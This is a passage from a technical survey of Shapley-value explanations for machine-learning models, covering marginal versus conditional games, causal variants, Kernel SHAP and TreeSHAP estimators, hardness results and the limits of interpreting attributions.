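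The argument separates a person's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. These are normally the same, but an analyst can enter a different income without changing the person's age or job. The numbers entered are the causes of the output, whatever causes income or age in the world. If the analyst sets the inputs in $S$ and leaves the others to vary naturally, the expected output is

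$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

This is the marginal expectation, which requires no knowledge of how the real features affect one another. Janzing and colleagues say that Datta, Sen and Zick had already made the main points.

They also compared the two games on linear models, using simulated normally distributed features and smartphone recordings of human movement. They checked each feature's estimated contribution against its coefficient times its difference from the mean, and the marginal estimates were closer. But in a linear model that product is itself the marginal contribution, so the experiments measure how far conditional contributions depart from marginal ones and cannot show which game is correct.

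Rozenfeld makes a causal argument against the conditional game. For two features, he shows that conditional contributions are the average of two causal explanations, one in which $x_1$ influences $x_2$ and one in which $x_2$ influences $x_1$. In the example with $f = x_1$, the first explanation gives the features $1/2$ and 0, the second gives them 0 and $1/2$, and the average is $1/4$ each. He concludes that the conditional game treats correlation as causation and that analysts should avoid it. This follows if a contribution is meant as a causal effect. If it is meant to measure what a feature reveals, it implies nothing about causes, and the calculation only averages over the two orders in which the values can be learned.

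The dispute affects what the name SHAP means. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional expectations and used marginal ones only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues say that the marginal expectation is the right quantity, and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional expectation make it worse. By November 2019, the SHAP library's explainer for tree models had switched to marginal expectations. The conditional definition remained in use, and Bucur still described it as "a common choice" in a 2025 talk.

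### Inputs that never occur

The problem with the marginal game is that it can evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs. If it combines one person's driving licence with another person's age, the result may be a licensed driver of 12. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, in which someone who has never married can be listed as a husband. The baseline game also creates such inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that in images it mixes real pixels with black ones.

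A model's training data give no information about what it should output in these cases. In the example where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the model $101x_1 - 100x_2$ makes the same predictions as the simpler model $x_1$ on every input that can occur. But its marginal contributions at $(1, 1)$ are 50.5 and $-50$, compared with $1/2$ and 0 for the simpler model. The large numbers correctly describe what would happen if someone changed one input alone, but they come entirely from the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which never occur. The conditional game gives each feature $1/4$ in both models.

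In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested the effect on simulated data with 20 features. In 99% of cases, all features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a model that detected these outliers without error, then checked whether the first five features received the five largest contributions.

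In the marginal game, a quarter of the explanations failed this check with very little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional game failed far less often. The marginal game had mixed values from normal cases with different hidden values, which created new outliers. Explanations are judged here by how the outliers arose in the data, a standard that suits the conditional game much as the linear standard of Janzing and colleagues suits the marginal one. The experiment still shows a practical danger, since most users would expect an explanation of a detected outlier to point to the unusual features.

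A developer can also exploit the difference between marginal and conditional values. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than \$50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The further training left 98.5% of its predictions unchanged. Averaged over the data set, the marginal value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional values stayed similar.

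Rozenfeld regards such problems as practical ones, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, and thinks analysts can often reduce them. This view is reasonable when a model gives sensible outputs for unusual inputs, but it offers little protection against a developer who has deliberately changed the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur.

### What a feature reveals

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for the conditional game because, when only some values are known, the conditional expectation is the guess at the model's output with the smallest expected squared error. They warn that marginal contributions can be very misleading when features depend on each other, even for a simple linear model. Their warning holds if the goal is the conditional quantity that Lundberg and Lee defined, which Aas and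 colleagues take as the true Shapley value, but a linear model is the easiest case for someone who wants marginal contributions.

If a classifier has learned the true probabilities, the conditional game assigns each coalition the probability of the class given the known features. The contributions then describe the data as much as the model. Frye and colleagues illustrated this using a survey of drug use and a model that predicted whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They compared the conditional values with values from training a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of features, an approach similar to Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja's 2009 method. The two sets of values agreed when averaged over the data set, although the conditional game used only the original model.

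This explains why the two sides draw opposite lessons about fairness. Suppose that in the example with $f = x_1$, the unused feature $x_2$ is a person's sex and $x_1$ is a perfect proxy for it. Sundararajan and Najmi would consider a contribution of $1/4$ for sex a false alarm, because the model does not use it. Frye and colleagues would consider it a correct warning, because the model treats men and women exactly as if it did. The conditional game gives the same contributions for this model as for one that uses sex directly, while the marginal game does not show that the two models have the same consequences. An analyst looking for discrimination needs to know both whether a model uses sex and whether it treats men and women as if it did.

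Conditional expectations are hard to estimate because there are many possible coalitions and few rows match any given set of values. Aas and colleagues extended SHAP's regression-based estimator in the R package *shapr*, with methods that include fitting a normal distribution and giving more weight to similar rows. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs. On the drug data, the network's mean squared error was 0.0441, close to the lowest possible error of 0.0436, while the marginal game's averages had an error of 0.0634.

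Olsen and colleagues compared several types of estimator. They recommend fitting a standard distribution if the analyst knows roughly what form the data take. Otherwise, they suggest either a model that generates the missing values or a regression model similar in form to the one being explained.

These methods can bring back the problem of sparse data. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that a sufficiently flexible network, trained as Frye and colleagues propose, reproduces the averages over exactly matching rows. In the extreme case, all features would again receive equal contributions. Strong limits on the network's flexibility can prevent this, but the analyst then has to decide how strong to make them.

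### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither game is better in general. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease wants an explanation that is true to the data and has little interest in one particular model, since many others might fit equally well.

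They tested the first case with a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by contribution and reset up to ten of them to their averages, starting at the top. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. No other ranking could have done better than the marginal one, because the model was linear in the log-odds of default, so resetting a feature to its average removed exactly its marginal contribution.

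The second case used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model was a type of regression that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. When genes were ranked by the average size of their contributions, the conditional game identified more of the 40 than the marginal game did, because it also gave credit to relevant genes that the model had left out.

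Chen and colleagues achieved similar results without conditional expectations by using marginal contributions and switching to a regression method that spreads its coefficients across correlated features. Fitting this model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. When the goal is to learn about the data, changing the model can therefore be a practical alternative to computing conditional expectations.

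Others have tried to avoid choosing between marginal and conditional expectations. Yeh and colleagues propose a value function that accounts for both the model's output and how likely the input is, and prove that it is the only one that satisfies their axioms. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) evaluate the model only on inputs within its domain of validity. Blöbaum and Minorics had earlier helped make the causal case for marginal expectations, but this paper criticises methods that rely on inputs outside the data distribution, and also criticises conditional methods for depending too heavily on that distribution.

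### Causes among the features

The loan experiment changed one input at a time and left the others alone. In life, a person who gains a qualification may also gain a better job and a higher income. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) includes such effects. Its value function is again $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, but the intervention now takes place in the world, so setting one feature also changes the features it influences. The contributions describe how the prediction would change if the person's circumstances were different.

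Frye, Rowat and Feige instead use causal knowledge to choose which feature orders to average over. Their asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom and include only orders in which known causes come before their effects, so a cause gets credit for everything it reveals about later features. They use conditional expectations, but Heskes and colleagues show that one can also use causal ones with this method.

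For the model $f = x_1$ and the instance $(1, 1)$, with the two features always equal, the methods give these contributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$:

| Method | $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | Another factor causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Causal | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 0 |
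| Asymmetric conditional | 1/2 and 0 | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Asymmetric causal | 1/2 and 0 | 0 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 0 |

The marginal and conditional games each give the same answer in every column because neither uses causal information. In the middle column, $x_2$ affects the output only through $x_1$. The causal method gives $x_2$ half the credit for this indirect effect, and the asymmetric methods give it all of the credit.

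Heskes and colleagues applied the methods to bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Their model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December. Both days were about 13 degrees Celsius, which is cool for October and warm for December. The marginal explanations were nearly the same for both days and gave most of the credit to temperature. The asymmetric ones emphasised the season, which influences temperature, and the causal ones divided the credit between season and temperature.

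Frye, Rowat and Feige used census data and placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education, marital status and occupation. Averaged over the data set, sex had a fairly small value in the ordinary conditional game but the largest of any feature in the asymmetric version, because it helps predict many later features.

These methods need information that the data alone may not provide. The user must supply at least a partial causal order and, for the causal version, judge whether related features influence each other or have a common cause. Asymmetric values are particularly sensitive to the order. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input normally contributes $1/4$. If the user says the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric contributions become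 0 and $1/2$, even though neither input affects the other. The symmetric causal contributions remain $1/4$ each.

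## Kernel SHAP, exact algorithms for trees and newer estimators

The value function defines the contributions, but computing them is a separate problem. Sampling random orderings works for any model, but each sampled increment is the difference in value between two coalitions and helps estimate the contribution of only one feature. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP (2017) instead fits a regression to the values of whole coalitions. TreeSHAP (2018) avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees.

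### The Shapley kernel

An additive explanation assigns a value to every coalition, namely $\phi_0$ plus the numbers of the features in it. In most games no set of numbers matches every coalition, but one can look for the numbers with the smallest weighted squared error:

$$\min_{\phi_0, \dots, \phi_n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} \pi(S) \Big[ \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i - v(S) \Big]^2.$$

LIME solves a problem of this kind with weights that its developers chose by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee showed that the solution equals the Shapley values if the weights are

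$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

This is the Shapley kernel. With four features, it gives these weights:

| Features in the coalition | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

For the empty and the full coalition, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. Any error on either would make the weighted loss infinite, so the fit must be exact for both. Therefore $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$, and the other coefficients sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, as efficiency requires. Software cannot use an infinite weight in a regression, so it treats these two equations as constraints and uses them to eliminate two unknowns.

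The game for "1 OR 1" is small enough to solve by hand. Its value is 0 for the empty coalition and $1/4$ for every other. With two features, each single-feature coalition has a weight of $1/2$, and the constraints give $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_2 = 1/4 - \phi_1$. The error to minimise is

$$\tfrac12\big(\phi_1 - \tfrac14\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(\phi_2 - \tfrac14\big)^2 = \tfrac12\big(\phi_1 - \tfrac14\big)^2 + \tfrac12\,\phi_1^2.$$

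Its derivative, $2\phi_1 - 1/4$, is zero at $\phi_1 = 1/8$, so $\phi_2$ is also $1/8$. These are the Shapley values found earlier. The explanation is wrong by $1/8$ for each single-feature coalition because the two features interact.

### Why the fit returns the Shapley values

Two features are too few to test the kernel, since any equal weights would give the same answer. The general proof compares two features $i$ and $j$. Moving a small amount from $\phi_j$ to $\phi_i$ leaves the total unchanged and alters the fitted value only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two. At the minimum, such a move cannot reduce the error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

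$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{\sum_{S} \pi(S \cup \{i\})\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\big]}{\sum_{S} \pi(S \cup \{i\})},$$

where $S$ runs over all coalitions without $i$ and $j$. The gap between the two numbers is therefore an average of what happens when $i$ takes the place of $j$.

The Shapley values have a gap of the same form. Subtracting the subset formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ cancels the terms $v(S)$ and $v(S \cup \{i,j\})$, and leaves an average of the same differences in which every size of $S$ counts equally. The kernel produces exactly this average, because

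$$\pi(S \cup \{i\}) = \frac{1}{n}\binom{n-2}{|S|}^{-1}.$$

With four features, $S$ can be empty, contain either of the other two features, or contain both. The weights for these four cases are $1/4$, $1/8$, $1/8$ and $1/4$, so each size of $S$ has a total weight of $1/4$. The regression and the Shapley formula therefore give the same gap between any two features' numbers. They also give the same sum over all the features, so each feature's number is the same under both.

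The result is older than SHAP. Lundberg and Lee say in a footnote that they came across an equivalent formulation in econometrics while preparing their paper. Abraham Charnes and three co-authors had published it in 1988 as a constrained minimisation problem for coalitional games.

### Estimating the regression from a sample

The full regression requires the value of every coalition, so it takes at least as much computation as the subset formula. Kernel SHAP draws coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the kernel, and fits a regression to their values. The regression is unweighted because the sampling already accounts for the kernel weights. Each evaluated coalition helps to estimate every feature's contribution.

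Mayer and Wüthrich point out that if the game is additive, the estimates are exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine all the unknowns. Sampling error comes from the part of the game that an additive explanation cannot fit.

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling algorithm and with LIME on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. For each tree, they took one feature of one input and ran each method 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations than the sampling algorithm to reach the same accuracy, and LIME's estimates could converge to values clearly different from the Shapley values.

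The 2017 test used Kernel SHAP with a debiased lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients to push small ones to zero and then corrects for the resulting distortion. Such a penalty suits a model that ignores 97 of its 100 features, but the theorem about the kernel holds only without a penalty. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, later found that the penalty did not help with a 333-feature model of kidney disease. The 2017 test also sampled each feature separately, so it does not show that Kernel SHAP beats methods that use one ordering for all features.

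### Bias, variance and pairs of coalitions

Kernel SHAP's estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample of coalitions grows, but it is unclear whether they are unbiased, or right on average, for a small sample. The regression combines two quantities calculated from the sampled coalitions, one for how often features appear together and one for the values of the coalitions in which each feature appears. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, noticed that the first can be calculated exactly, without a sample. Using the exact figures makes the estimator unbiased.

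It also makes the estimator much worse. Covert and Lee explained 100 predictions on each of four data sets and counted the samples needed to reach a given error. The table shows these counts relative to the fastest method.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, with pairs | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
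| Kernel SHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, with pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In an additive game, for example, if a feature happens to appear too often in the sample, both quantities in Kernel SHAP are off in the same way, and the errors cancel. The unbiased version corrects only one quantity, so the error in the other remains. In Covert and Lee's experiments, Kernel SHAP had almost no bias, and nearly all its error was variance.

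The methods "with pairs" also evaluate the complement of every sampled coalition, which contains all the features the coalition leaves out. This made Kernel SHAP about nine times faster on average. Because the constraints fix the sum of the fitted values for a coalition and its complement, a pair affects the regression only through the difference $v(S) - v(N \setminus S)$. An interaction between two features raises this difference if both are in $S$, lowers it by the same amount if both are outside, and has no effect if only one is in $S$. Two separate effects, one for each feature and each half the size of the interaction, would change the difference in the same way. Paired sampling therefore gives exact Shapley values for any game with interactions of at most two features, once there are enough pairs. Averaging over an ordering and its reverse is also exact for these games.

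Covert and Lee also supplied the error estimates that Kernel SHAP had lacked. Their method makes several independent estimates from smaller samples, measures how much they vary, and scales the variance down to the full sample size. This assumes that variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, which held in their experiments but they could not prove for Kernel SHAP. They use the same kind of rule as *permshap* to decide when to stop sampling.

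### How many evaluations guarantee a good fit

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed the probabilities with which Kernel SHAP draws coalitions. In regression, the leverage of an observation measures how much the fit depends on it, and sampling in proportion to leverage is a standard way to shrink a large regression without losing much accuracy. Calculating leverage usually requires going through every observation. Musco and Witter proved that for this regression the leverage of a coalition is simply

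$$\ell(S) = \binom{n}{|S|}^{-1}.$$

All coalition sizes have the same total leverage, so Leverage SHAP picks a size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. It reweights the sampled coalitions so that the regression still estimates the Shapley values. With 100 features, about 2% of the sampled coalitions have one or 99 features, compared with nearly 20% under Kernel SHAP's probabilities.

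For a fixed probability of failure, a number of evaluations proportional to $n \log n + n/\varepsilon$ is enough to bring the regression error within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. The resulting bound on the contributions is

$$\sum_i (\tilde\phi_i - \phi_i)^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma \sum_i \phi_i^2,$$

where $\tilde\phi_i$ is the estimate and $\gamma$ measures how badly even the best additive explanation fits the game. The guarantee is therefore weak for models with strong interactions. In the experiments, too, all the regression-based methods became less accurate as $\gamma$ rose.

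Musco and Witter tested the method on boosted trees for eight data sets, where exact Shapley values were available for comparison. With ten evaluations per feature, the median squared error, as a fraction of the sum of the squared contributions, was as follows on four of them:

| Method | California | Adult | NHANES | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Kernel SHAP | 0.0177 | 0.0412 | 0.0380 | 0.0876 |
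| Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library | 0.0021 | 0.0049 | 0.0041 | 0.0161 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 | 0.0092 |

Because these errors are squared, the 0.0092 for Communities corresponds to a typical error of about 10%. Leverage SHAP and the library's Kernel SHAP both use pairs and avoid drawing the same coalition twice, so comparing the last two rows is the most direct way to see the effect of the new probabilities. The new probabilities cut the error by about half on average across the eight data sets. Pairing had a larger effect, reducing the error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size. The experiments used a version that fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance, which the proof does not strictly cover.

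When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, Kernel SHAP itself had no comparable guarantee. Tyler Chen and colleagues provided one in 2025, but later work has not settled how much the choice of probabilities matters in theory. *Adalina* (2026) proves a bound for the unbiased version of Kernel SHAP that is proportional to $n \log n / \varepsilon^2$ with either set of probabilities, though the constant is nine times larger for leverage sampling. Here $\varepsilon$ is now the error of the whole list of contributions. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) studies when the usual large-sample formula describes the error well. A sample size proportional to $n \log^2 n$ is enough for Leverage SHAP, compared with $n \log^4 n$ for Kernel SHAP.

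All of these are upper bounds, and a real model can need far fewer evaluations. If every coalition's value is between −1 and 1, the bound in *Adalina* for Kernel SHAP's original probabilities guarantees an error below 0.1 with 99% probability after about 98,000 evaluations for ten features. That bound is useless because ten features form only 1,024 coalitions, which can all be evaluated. For 30 features, the bound is about 430,000 evaluations, far fewer than the more than one billion coalitions.

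### Fitting the interactions as well

Another way to reduce the error is to fit a richer function, since the error comes from the part of the game the regression doesn't fit. *PolySHAP* adds interaction terms to the regression and derives the Shapley values from the fitted polynomial. If the sample includes every coalition, the result is the same as with the additive fit, because the additive fit to the best-fitting polynomial is also the additive fit to the game.

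Including pairs of features makes the regression larger. Thirty features have 435 pairs, so including every pair raises the number of terms from 30 to 465. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that solving the regression takes time proportional to the square of the number of terms, which makes it about 240 times slower for the same sample. The sample must also grow, because the guarantee for leverage sampling now depends on the number of terms instead of the number of features. Including pairs can still be worthwhile if the model takes much longer to make a prediction than it takes to solve the regression.

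*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) allows any learned function in place of the polynomial. By additivity, the Shapley values of a game are those of the fitted function plus those of the remainder, which sampling can estimate. Fitting the function on one part of the sample and estimating the remainder on another keeps the result unbiased. The variance depends on how well the function fits the game, whereas in ordinary sampling of increments it depends on their size. The method helps only if the Shapley values of the fitted function are easy to compute, as they are for decision trees.

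### Following every coalition down a tree

A decision tree sends an input down one branch at each split, depending on the value of one feature, until it reaches a leaf that contains the output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) defines the value of a coalition also by descending the tree. If the coalition contains the feature at a split, the calculation follows the branch that the explained instance takes. If not, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training rows went each way.

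In one of their examples, a tree scores a person's risk of a disease at 80 if the person has both a fever and a cough, and at 0 otherwise. It splits on fever first, and a quarter of the training rows have each combination of symptoms. For a person with both symptoms, the expected score is 20 if neither is known, 40 if one is known and 80 if both are. Each symptom adds 20 if it is revealed first and 40 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30.

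An earlier method by the data scientist Ando Saabas follows only the tree's order of splits. Fever raises the expected score from 20 to 40, so it gets 20 points, and cough gets the remaining 40. A second example model adds 10 points for any cough, and its tree splits on cough first.

| Model | Shapley values of fever and cough | Saabas's values of fever and cough |
|---|---|---|
| 80 points for both symptoms | 30 and 30 | 20 and 40 |
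| The same, plus 10 for a cough | 30 and 35 | 40 and 25 |

Cough matters more in the second model, but Saabas's method gives it less credit, which violates consistency. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points in the first model, an equal split was the most common answer.

Applying the descent to every coalition separately would take exponential time, so TreeSHAP goes down the tree once and tracks all the coalitions together. For each feature on the path to a leaf, it stores two shares. The first applies to coalitions that lack the feature and is the share of training rows that take this path at the feature's splits. The second applies to coalitions that contain the feature and is 1 if the explained instance takes the path at those splits and 0 if it doesn't. TreeSHAP multiplies these shares as it descends, keeping a separate total for each coalition size because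 the Shapley weights depend on size.

At the leaf, it takes each feature on the path in turn, removes that feature's shares from the totals and adds up what remains. It then multiplies this sum by the difference between the feature's two shares and by the leaf's output to get the feature's contribution from this leaf. For fever and the leaf with 80 points, the sum covers the cases where cough is unknown and where it is known, and equals $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34$. Multiplying by $1 - \tfrac12$ and by 80 gives 30, as before. The other leaves output 0, so they add nothing.

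Features not on the path are dummies for that leaf, so the work depends on the tree's depth, not the total number of features. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the running time is proportional to $TLD^2$, compared with $TL2^n$ for the direct calculation. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. For the kidney disease model, the 2019 paper estimated that methods that treat the model as a black box would need almost two days of processor time to explain the whole data set with little sampling error.

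### Two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP's descent through the tree generally doesn't give the conditional expectation it is meant to compute. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) shows this with six training rows and two binary features. The rows are $(0,0)$ twice, $(0,1)$ once, $(1,0)$ once and $(1,1)$ twice, and the tree splits on $x_1$ first. If we know only that $x_2 = 0$, the conditional expectation weights the output for $(0,0)$ by $2/3$ and the output for $(1,0)$ by $1/3$. TreeSHAP weights each by $1/2$, because half of all rows go each way at the first split and it does not account for what $x_2$ reveals about $x_1$.

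Equal weights happen to be correct for the marginal expectation. But if only $x_1$ is known, the same tree gives the conditional expectation, since the split on $x_2$ counts only the rows that share the known value of $x_1$. This version of TreeSHAP, called path-dependent, therefore mixes the two games in a way that depends on the layout of the tree. Suppose that the output is 1 for $(0,0)$ and 0 otherwise, and that we explain the prediction for $(0,0)$:

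| Method | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ at the first split | 0.417 | 0.250 |
| Path-dependent, $x_2$ at the first split | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| Conditional game | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Marginal game | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The features play identical roles in the data and in the model's output, and both games give them equal values. The path-dependent version favours whichever feature comes first in the tree, even though both trees make the same predictions. Its results are exact Shapley values, but of a game that depends on the tree's structure as well as its predictions.

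The interventional version, which the 2019 paper describes, computes the marginal game exactly for a chosen set of background rows. It compares the explained instance with one background row at a time. If both go the same way at a split, the algorithm follows them. If they part, it explores both branches and notes whose value each one requires. A leaf that requires $a$ features from the instance and $b$ from the background row is reachable only for coalitions that include all of the first group and none of the second. The algorithm then adds the leaf's output times

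$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

to the contribution of each of the $a$ features, and subtracts the output times $a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$ from that of each of the $b$ features. With $R$ background rows, the running time is proportional to $TRL$. The same method can explain a transformed output, such as a probability instead of log-odds. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background rows, which for trees of depth 10 makes the cost similar to that of the path-dependent version.

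### Linear models and neural networks

Linear SHAP computes the contribution of feature $i$ as $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$. This formula is exact for the marginal game of any linear model, but it gives conditional contributions only if the features are independent.

Deep SHAP, which combines the Shapley values of a neural network's parts, makes stronger assumptions. The parts are simple, such as a linear layer or a unit that outputs the maximum of its inputs. For a maximum, Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of inputs. To combine the parts, Deep SHAP divides each Shapley value by the difference between the input and its average, which gives a slope, and multiplies the slopes backwards through the network. This treats the features as independent and the connections between the parts as linear. The method is fast, but its results are approximate,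 and extra computation does not bring them closer to the Shapley values of the whole network.

### When exact values are out of reach

Van den Broeck and colleagues asked which models allow an exact calculation in polynomial time. For independent features, they proved that computing the contributions is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. One direction is simple, because subtracting the sum of the contributions from the prediction gives the average. The other direction uses the expected output when each feature is known with the same probability $q$. This is a weighted average of the coalition values, and it equals the model's average output under altered feature probabilities. Each $q$ weights the coalition sizes differently, so enough values of $q$ give a system of linear equations for the total value at each size.

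| Exact values in polynomial time | #P-hard |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | Logistic regression |
| Decision trees, random forests and boosted trees | Neural networks with sigmoid units |
| Factorization machines | Naive Bayes classifiers |
| Logical formulas in certain compact forms, such as binary decision diagrams | General logical formulas in standard AND/OR forms |

A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for one. Logistic regression is the surprising case. The proof uses it to count the ways of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each feature decides whether one number is in the first group, and the weights are so large that the output is close to 1 if that group has more than half the total and close to 0 otherwise. For the numbers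 1, 2 and 3, three of the eight possible groups have more than half the total, so the average output is about $3/8$. By symmetry, another three have less than half, so we can infer that the remaining two have exactly half. The difficulty comes from explaining the probability, since the model's log-odds are linear and Linear SHAP can explain them directly.

When features depend on each other, contributions in the conditional game are hard to compute for nearly every model. If the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which they are independent once the value of one of them is known, computing the contributions is NP-hard even for a model that outputs a single feature. The problem is also #P-hard if the distribution consists of the rows of a data set, although averaging the model's output over those rows is easy. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that no correction to path-dependent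 TreeSHAP could make it compute exact conditional contributions in polynomial time, unless all #P problems can be solved in polynomial time. This result does not apply to interventional TreeSHAP because it uses the marginal game.

These results concern exact values in the worst case. Sampling can still achieve a small absolute error for the hard models, but Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing a small relative error for every game is NP-hard.

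## What can be inferred from one explanation

Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 30% probability of default, the average prediction (the null prediction) is 20%, and the applicant's income contributes 6 percentage points. Income then accounts for 6 of the 10 points between this prediction and the average. This figure depends on the game, so reporting it fully requires specifying the value function, the reference population and the list of features. In the marginal game, it means that replacing other people's incomes with this applicant's raises the model's expected output by 6 points, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features.

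A reader cannot tell from income's Shapley value alone whether a higher income would reduce the predicted risk, whether the prediction depended on income, whether low incomes cause defaults, or whether income will count equally against the next applicant who earns the same. Each of these is true for some models and false for others.

### Changing the feature

Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with independent features that both average zero, and the instance $(10, 0.1)$. The output is 1 and the null prediction is 0. If we know only one feature, the expected output is still 0, because the other feature averages zero. The first feature to become known therefore adds 0 and the second adds 1, so averaging over both orders gives each feature a contribution of 0.5.

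The two contributions are equal even though the output is a hundred times more sensitive to $x_2$ than to $x_1$, so sensitivity cannot be inferred from them. Raising $x_1$ by one unit, from 10 to 11, raises the output from 1 to 1.1. Raising $x_2$ by one unit, from 0.1 to 1.1, raises the output from 1 to 11.

The features are equal in other respects. A 10% increase in either one raises the output by 10%, and resetting either one to its average reduces the output to zero. Resetting a feature changes the output by 1, but its contribution is only 0.5 because the contribution also counts the orders in which the other feature is still unknown. The equality of the contributions also depends on the averages. If both features averaged 1 instead of 0, their contributions for the same instance would be 4.95 and −4.95, even though a 10% increase in either one would still raise the output by 10%.

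In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Elizabeth Kumar and three colleagues consider a model whose output is the product of its features. If the $d$ features are independent and average zero, each contributes $f(x)/d$, however large or small its own value. They connect this with the additivity axiom, which they consider better suited to additive models. However, the features are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry and efficiency force equal shares even without additivity. The example is also extreme, because the whole output comes from one interaction among all the features.

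Contributions can mislead even when features don't interact. In another example from the same paper, a model with a single feature computes $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the contribution is 2. This person might see that $x$ is above average and its contribution is positive, and try to raise $x$ further, but the output is already at its maximum and would fall to 1 at $x = 2$.

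Even in a linear model, the sign of a contribution may not match the direction of the feature's effect. In the earlier model $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, raising $x_1$ always raises the output, but the value $x_1 = -\tfrac12$ contributes $-1$ because it is below average. Dividing the contribution by the difference between the value and the average recovers the coefficient, but only because the model is linear.

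A feature can affect a prediction and still have a Shapley value near zero, because positive and negative increments can cancel. Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study who should be eligible for cancer drug trials, and concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on patients' relative risk of death, which does not follow. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, and ask whether interpreting Shapley values more carefully could avoid such errors.

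### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a small interval around its current value and the others stay fixed. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. After seeing the contributions, the user can choose between the hypotheses by any rule, including a randomized one.

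They judge the rule by its worst case. Its specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis among all the models for which that hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the corresponding figure for the second hypothesis. The theorem is that

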